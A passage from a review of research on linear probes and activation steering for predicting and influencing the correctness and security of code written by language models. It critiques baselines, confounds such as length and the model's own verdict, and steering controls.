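More basically, "correctness" may not be one direction. A deleted statement and an inverted condition can both make a program fail, but a model may represent them differently. If so, a direction fitted on one type of fault should do poorly on another, even if both are realistic. The high score on held-out mutants doesn't rule this out, because those mutants came from the same mix of edits as the fitting set. Researchers could test it by fitting a direction on arithmetic edits alone and evaluating it on deleted statements.

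A direction can also fail to transfer even when it does contain correctness. Suppose the hidden state has one feature for correctness and another for familiarity, meaning how closely the code resembles what the model itself would write. Here are invented average differences between the correct and the faulty program in each kind of pair:

| Pair | Correctness | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and failed attempt | +1 | −3 |
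| Reference solution and mutant | +1 | +2 |

Failed attempts are more familiar than the reference solution because language models wrote them, and mutants are less familiar because an arbitrary edit disrupts the code. With the averaging method, each row is also the direction fitted on that kind of pair. To find how far apart a direction puts the correct and faulty programs, multiply the direction by the difference, feature by feature, and add the results:

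- Ordinary direction on ordinary pairs: 1 × 1 + (−3) × (−3) = 10
- Mutant direction on mutant pairs: 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5
- Mutant direction on ordinary pairs: 1 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = −5

Each direction ranks its own pairs correctly, but the mutant direction ranks ordinary pairs the wrong way round, even though both give correctness the same weight. The ordinary direction also scores −5 on mutants, so on this account the missing test would give a poor result too.

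This could explain why the mutant direction scored only 17.5% to 22.7% on BigCodeBench across all four models, although an uninformative direction should score about 25%. It also fits the token probabilities, which strongly favoured the failed attempts on BigCodeBench. On HumanEval, selecting by token probability picked out the reference solution 21% to 37% of the time, so familiarity would interfere less, and the mutant direction transferred much better there. But neither study measured how probable the mutants were.

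Isolating the fault lowered accuracy on both benchmarks. It should have raised accuracy if a model had a single direction for correctness and the other differences in ordinary pairs only blurred it, so the results rule out that simple idea. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy and judging an independent attempt are "not the same property", and that what a direction captures depends on the pairs used to fit it. They acknowledge that their mutants may be unrealistic and suggest that faults closer to models' own mistakes could narrow the gap. Their conclusion describes the results fairly, but it doesn't settle why the two tasks differ, since mutants and failed attempts differ in authorship, familiarity and type of fault all at once.

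A simple improvement would be to keep some of the mutants that pass the tests. Researchers could then test a probe on edited programs that work and edited programs that don't, so the presence of an edit would no longer reveal the label. Some signal survives small edits in at least one kind of model. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on mutants for a diffusion model, which writes code by repeatedly revising a whole draft.

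### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Security patches provide a natural form of controlled pair, in which the fault is one that a programmer really made. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on Python functions from SVEN, the set of vulnerable and fixed functions that Yu and colleagues also used. The training data covered four types of weakness, including SQL injection. He then tested the probes on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from another collection, PatchEval, and counted how often the vulnerable version scored higher than its fix:

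| Model | AUROC on held-out SVEN functions | PatchEval, weakness types seen in training (%) | PatchEval, new weakness types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.846 | 75.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.821 | 79.8 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.844 | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.771 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.787 | 66.3 | 66.7 |

The cleanest comparison uses the 147 new vulnerabilities that were fixed by changing a single function. The probes ranked 61% to 67% of these pairs correctly, while guessing would get half right. The signal is modest, but it was better than chance for all five models, and the split of the SVEN data kept each project's functions together.

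Probes on the two Qwen models lost about 10 points on new types of weakness, which suggests that they had partly learned cues specific to the four training types. Probes on the other three models lost 3 points or less, so they must have used something common to many patches, which could be a missing safety check or a superficial trace of patching.

Wiryadi compares the probes only with prompts that ask the same model whether a function is vulnerable. The paper, including its appendix, has no baseline built from length, word counts or any other surface feature. The probes' lead over prompting therefore shows that they extract more from the hidden states than the prompts do, but not that they would beat a baseline built from surface features.

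Length is the obvious baseline to add. In PrimeVul's C and C++ pairs, the fixed version is longer about 81% of the time. If Python patches followed the same pattern, calling the shorter version vulnerable would beat all five probes. The probes could also easily have picked up length. For four of the models, Wiryadi took the maximum of each hidden-state dimension over all of a function's tokens, and for the fifth he used a variant of this. These maximums tend to rise with length because longer functions have more tokens.

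Added length is a less likely explanation for the AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on SVEN, because those scores compare different functions, which probably vary in length far more than a patch changes them. Individual words are a more plausible shortcut, since fixes for the same weakness often call the same library functions. A TF-IDF baseline would measure how well words alone separate faulty functions from fixed ones.

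### Nearly identical prompts

Researchers can also keep the prompt almost constant and let the model write the code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) changed one character, three characters or one token of a prompt at a time. They tested three models of 30 to 70 billion parameters on CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether code works and whether it is secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its target folder.

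The resulting programs can differ a great deal, so they aren't controlled pairs. But the prompts are so similar that topic and difficulty can hardly explain which prompts lead to secure code. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe on prompt-final hidden states for each combination of model, programming language and weakness. Differences between languages or types of weakness therefore can't raise a probe's score, though they could inflate a score pooled over the whole benchmark.

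The probes predicted whether code was both working and secure with an average AUROC of about 0.70. The average was 0.753 for weaknesses in handling untrusted input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for unsafe settings, such as a weak encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model plans an input check before it starts writing but chooses a setting only when it reaches that line. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but they grouped the weaknesses by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, so the p-value may be too low.

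The position of the edit could still be a shortcut. Edits in the middle of a prompt did the most harm on average, and a few positions were so sensitive that nearly every edit there changed the outcome. The study made 18 edits to each token and randomly held out 20% of the edited prompts for testing, so nearly every token edited in the test set was also edited in the training set. A probe could detect which token had changed and predict the outcome from the results of the other edits to it. This shortcut wouldn't work everywhere, because for most tokens only a few of the 18 edits had any effect. Sternfeld and colleagues report no baseline that uses position alone. Keeping all edits to a token on the same side of the split would show how much of the 0.70 remains.

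## Does the probe beat the model's own confidence, and does the model use the signal?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and a user can also ask it whether its program is correct. Neither the probabilities nor the answer requires a probe, so if either predicts correctness as well as a probe does, there is little practical reason to train one.

Output confidence doesn't belong in the same series of baselines as TF-IDF, because the model computes it from its own hidden states. A probe that ties with TF-IDF may have found a shortcut in the text, while one that ties with output confidence is no better than a signal the model already produces. The probe and output confidence may still both depend on the same shortcut, such as problem difficulty.

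### Three kinds of output confidence

**Token probability** measures how likely the model was to write this particular program. The usual version averages over the program's T tokens:

confidence = (1/T) × the sum of log p(token | everything before it)

Without the division by T, long programs would almost always score lower than short ones. But a common mistake can be more probable than an unusual correct solution, and a single uncertain token can have little effect on the average. Suppose a model gives every token in a 100-token program a probability of 0.99. If one operator gets 0.5 instead, the average, converted back to a probability, falls only from 0.990 to 0.983.

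**Verdict probability** is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token when it is shown the problem and the program and asked whether the program is correct. Campos and colleagues tested this form of output confidence, and it almost closed the gap with the probe in new programming languages.

**A written verdict** is the answer the model writes, either "Yes" or "No" or a rating such as the seven levels from "Very low" to "Very high" that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used. A yes/no answer gives only two scores, so many pairs of programs tie, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. In the study by Campos and colleagues, the verdicts scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on this measure. A probe that beats written verdicts may still do worse than the probabilities the model assigns to those verdicts.

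A poorly calibrated confidence score can still serve as a baseline. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found an expected calibration error of about 0.80 when it used token probability to estimate whether code was secure. This error is the average gap between confidence and the true success rate, so a model that is 95% confident in code that is secure 15% of the time has an error of 0.80. The token probabilities could still rank secure programs above insecure ones. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a two-parameter correction that shifts and stretches the scores. This can fix the calibration without changing the ranking, so AUROC stays the same.

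### Confidence in diffusion models

Miglani and colleagues compared probes with output confidence in a study of six diffusion models, the largest with about 102 billion parameters. These models revise a draft whose tokens start out masked, so a sign of a fault could appear while the program can still change.

For each model, the researchers averaged the hidden states over each response. Their probe was the direction from the mean for failing programs to the mean for passing ones. They compared only attempts at the same MBPP+ problem, so problem difficulty can't explain the scores. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for LLaDA-flash.

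The mutant AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 mentioned earlier came from DiffuCoder, on 392 edited MBPP+ programs and 334 edited HumanEval+ programs that still compiled. Another test, on mutants of the model's own programs, gave 0.774. For LLaDA-flash and Stable-DiffCoder, the mutants included both passing and failing programs, so a probe couldn't predict the label just by detecting an edit. The best AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.73, respectively. Given these scores, style is unlikely to explain the whole signal.

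The comparison with confidence used DiffuCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary model that writes from left to right:

| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 (token entropy), 0.798 (masked program) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 (token probability) |

Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so low entropy counts as confidence. The masked score measures how probable the program's tokens are when the whole program is hidden.

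The probe scores slightly higher than the model's confidence for DiffuCoder and lower for Qwen2.5-Coder. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers chose its layer using the same scores they report, while confidence has no layer to choose. They conclude that the probes have no consistent advantage, and they make no claims about statistical significance because they found faults in their resampling procedure. Nineteen problems are also too few to show that the two methods are equally good, and similar AUROCs don't show that they detect the same failures. Comparing a classifier that combines both methods with confidence alone would test whether the probe adds anything.

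### Correctness or the model's own verdict?

A probe trained on correctness labels may actually detect whether the model would accept its own answer. The two usually agree, so the probe can score well either way. Here are 200 invented programs:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 80 (group A) | 20 (group B) |
| Fails the tests | 20 (group C) | 80 (group D) |

A probe that detected only the model's verdict would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. Comparing groups B and C would identify such a probe, because it would rank every faulty program in C, which the model judged correct, above every correct program in B, which the model judged faulty.

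Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran this test on maths problems and questions about film actors. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. When a question produced both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model whether each was correct. He kept the pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers. He took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before asking the model for a verdict.

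Lu fitted a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the model's verdicts, and tested it on groups B and C from the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to follow the model's verdict rather than correctness, ranking wrong answers the model accepted above correct ones it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874.

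He then fitted separate directions, using the average hidden state of each group:

verdict direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The verdict direction compares accepted answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction does the reverse. These are the AUROCs on groups B and C, with each direction predicting its own label:

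| Tested on | Verdict direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on the same subject | 0.649 to 0.915 | 0.219 to 0.483 in seven of eight cases |
| The other subject | 0.572 to 0.928 | 0.167 to 0.441 |
| Multiple-choice tests (MMLU and TruthfulQA) | 0.544 to 0.823 | 0.206 to 0.487 |

In the remaining case, Llama 3.1 8B on maths, the correctness direction did better than chance and slightly better than the verdict direction.

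Even a modest trace of the verdict in the correctness direction can push its score below 0.5, because correctness and verdict are opposite labels in groups B and C. A more persuasive analysis used all four groups and adjusted for differences between questions. Both directions still tracked the verdict more strongly than correctness when Lu applied them to the other subject. The verdict direction also kept its advantage after he removed the linear effects of token probability and answer length.

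Lu used only confident verdicts and linear directions, and didn't test code. But a test on code would need little new data, since Campos and colleagues already have a verdict and a test result for every candidate. In one procedure, they trained a probe to predict the verdict using only candidates the model had judged correctly. The two agree on all of these candidates, so the training data couldn't distinguish the verdict from the test result.

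Labels can also reflect another model's judgment. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses features of the model's internal computation to predict whether each line of a program is correct. GPT-4o labeled the lines, so the classifier may have partly learned which lines GPT-4o would label correct.

### Information the model may not use

A probe that detects correctness doesn't show that correctness affects what the model writes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a network can encode a property that is useless for its task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. They then probed the networks for tense on ordinary sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

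For a typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. Starting from random vectors lowered accuracy to about 63% for both versions, still better than guessing. In an artificial task, the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The probe detected the letter well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

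A code model's hidden states could similarly distinguish correct programs from faulty ones because of something it computed for another purpose. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can change the hidden state h along the probe's direction v, where v has length 1:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (v · h)v

The number α sets the strength and sign of the added direction. Adding a direction, also called steering, tests whether it changes the output, and removing it tests whether the output gets worse. The main control in both cases is to repeat the intervention with random directions, because any large enough disturbance can break a program.

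Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to test which grammatical properties BERT needs. They removed every direction from which a linear classifier could predict a property, then measured how often BERT predicted the right word for each position in a text it could see. All figures are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before | After removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
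|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. They suggest that the model may have used it in earlier layers. Across all six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property harmed word prediction.

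The last row shows why a random-direction control matters. Erasing grammatical relations took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this removal method with two newer ones. With the old method, random removal hurt the model more than targeted removal in two of three cases. This didn't happen with the newer methods.

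### Steering towards correct code

Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder along the probe's direction. The model solved 43.3% of problems without steering, an average of 42.9% when steered along ten random directions, 38.8% when steered towards passing programs, and 29.8% when steered towards failing ones.

They then ran further tests on 30 tasks, some of which changed only the positions that were still masked:

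| Intervention | Pass | Compile but fail | Don't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Towards passing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Towards passing, masked positions only | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Towards failing | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Towards failing, masked positions only | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Random direction added | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Random direction subtracted | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Pushing towards failure did much more damage than pushing in random directions, so the probe's direction has some specific effect on the output. But the table contains little evidence that it affects the program's logic. The number of programs that compile but fail stays at 11, and the entire net loss shows up as programs that no longer compile. The direction may mainly affect whether the model writes valid Python.

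Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict on correctness is too coarse to repair code, because one failing program needs a different boundary condition and another needs a different algorithm. Later layers might also compensate for the steering. Miglani and colleagues also trained a separate direction to make reference solutions more probable, but steering with it worked less well, and the model solved only 5 tasks.

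Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, corrected a few of Gemma-2-2b's wrong solutions to MBPP problems by steering the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose a feature that was active more often at the end of prompts the model went on to solve, and added its direction to the hidden state while the model wrote its solutions.

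Steering fixed 11 of the 272 failing programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of the 116 passing ones (14.66%). Steering every problem would therefore reduce the number solved from 116 to 110.

Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when another feature predicts an error. They consider that feature reliable because its F1 is 0.821. But the model failed about 70% of the problems, so always predicting failure would give an F1 of about 0.82. The feature's AUROC was only about 0.6. Its precision and recall imply that it would flag about 381 of the 388 programs, so selective steering would be almost the same as steering everything.

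Their removal experiment had a much larger effect. They changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the steering feature's direction, which broke 83.62% of the programs that had passed. Removing a control feature that didn't distinguish passes from failures broke 18.97%. These results clearly support their conclusion that the direction matters for generation. But without it, the model produced comments or empty strings instead of programs, so it may be needed to write any code at all, correct or not. Adding the direction also made spaces, tabs and comment markers more probable, which suggests a role in formatting. A better control would be a feature that is equally active but marks something unrelated to correctness, such as the start of a code block.

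### Where to intervene

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied five types of security weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. For each weakness, they trained a probe on every attention head (the separate units that make up each attention module) and kept the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. They then switched off one head at a time and measured how much the model's preference for secure code changed.

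The correlation between a head's probe rank and its effect was close to zero for every weakness, between −0.072 and 0.023. The most influential head ranked no higher than 64th. This evidence is limited because the test covered only the quarter of the model's 1,024 heads with the best probe scores, and a correlation is harder to detect among heads with similar scores.

The choice of heads made a large difference when Yan and Yao steered the model towards secure code. These are the results for cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets attackers run scripts in another user's browser. Each row covers 51 tasks, with GPT-4.1 judging whether the code works:

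| Method | Vulnerable (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 54.9 | 90.2 |
| Steering the heads with the best probes | 52.9 | 90.2 |
| Steering the most influential heads | 17.6 | 78.4 |
| The same, plus a separate correctness direction | 3.9 | 82.3 |
| A prompt listing mistakes to avoid | 15.7 | 86.3 |

The prompt did better on both measures than steering the most influential heads with a single direction, so steering needs a prompting baseline as well as random directions. Only steering with two directions produced fewer vulnerable programs than the prompt, but it also produced a lower share of correct programs than the prompt did. Yan and Yao chose the steering settings in this table using the evaluation tasks, which favours steering over the prompt.

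A lower vulnerability rate can also be misleading by itself, because a program that does nothing is rarely vulnerable. For code injection, steering the most influential heads cut the share of vulnerable programs from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the share of correct programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%.

### Surface effects of steering

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 study of two Qwen2.5-Coder models, makes the strongest claim for steering. It reports that adding a correctness direction raised the share of MBPP+ problems solved by up to 15.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. The study concludes that a single direction encodes correctness and causally affects the code the models write.

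Steering that both repairs and breaks programs is better evidence that the model uses the signal than steering that only breaks them, because a random disturbance is unlikely to repair many programs. But "up to" refers to the best result, and using the test problems to choose the steering strength or layer would inflate it. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison with random directions or a check on the length or format of the programs.

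Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that the direction represents correctness. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 problems only because it adds an explanation that the test program tries to run as code. Adding a direction that makes the model stop after the last line of code would fix all 20, and subtracting it would produce more explanations and more failures. Researchers could then raise or lower the pass rate with a direction that represents only when to stop.

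Steering can change surface choices, such as which programming language or library a model uses. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) added directions that made three code models much more likely to use a particular language or library. The directions often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice. If a "correctness" direction moved a model towards a library it handles well, more programs would pass without any change in how the model represents correctness.

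The scoring method can also make steering results misleading. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered six models on factual questions and counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference answers than with the listed wrong ones. Steering along a direction could raise that score just by changing the model's wording. Unit tests are much less prone to this problem, but a change of format can still raise the pass rate.

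Researchers can test for these effects with baselines for the intervention itself. They could fit one direction to the difference between long and short passing programs, and another to the difference between passing programs with and without an explanation. Because all of these programs pass, neither direction would come from comparing correct and faulty code. If adding one of them raised the pass rate as much as the correctness direction did, length or format would be enough to explain the improvement. Researchers should also compare programs before and after steering, because a repair that changes a faulty condition is better evidence than one that only removes text after the code.
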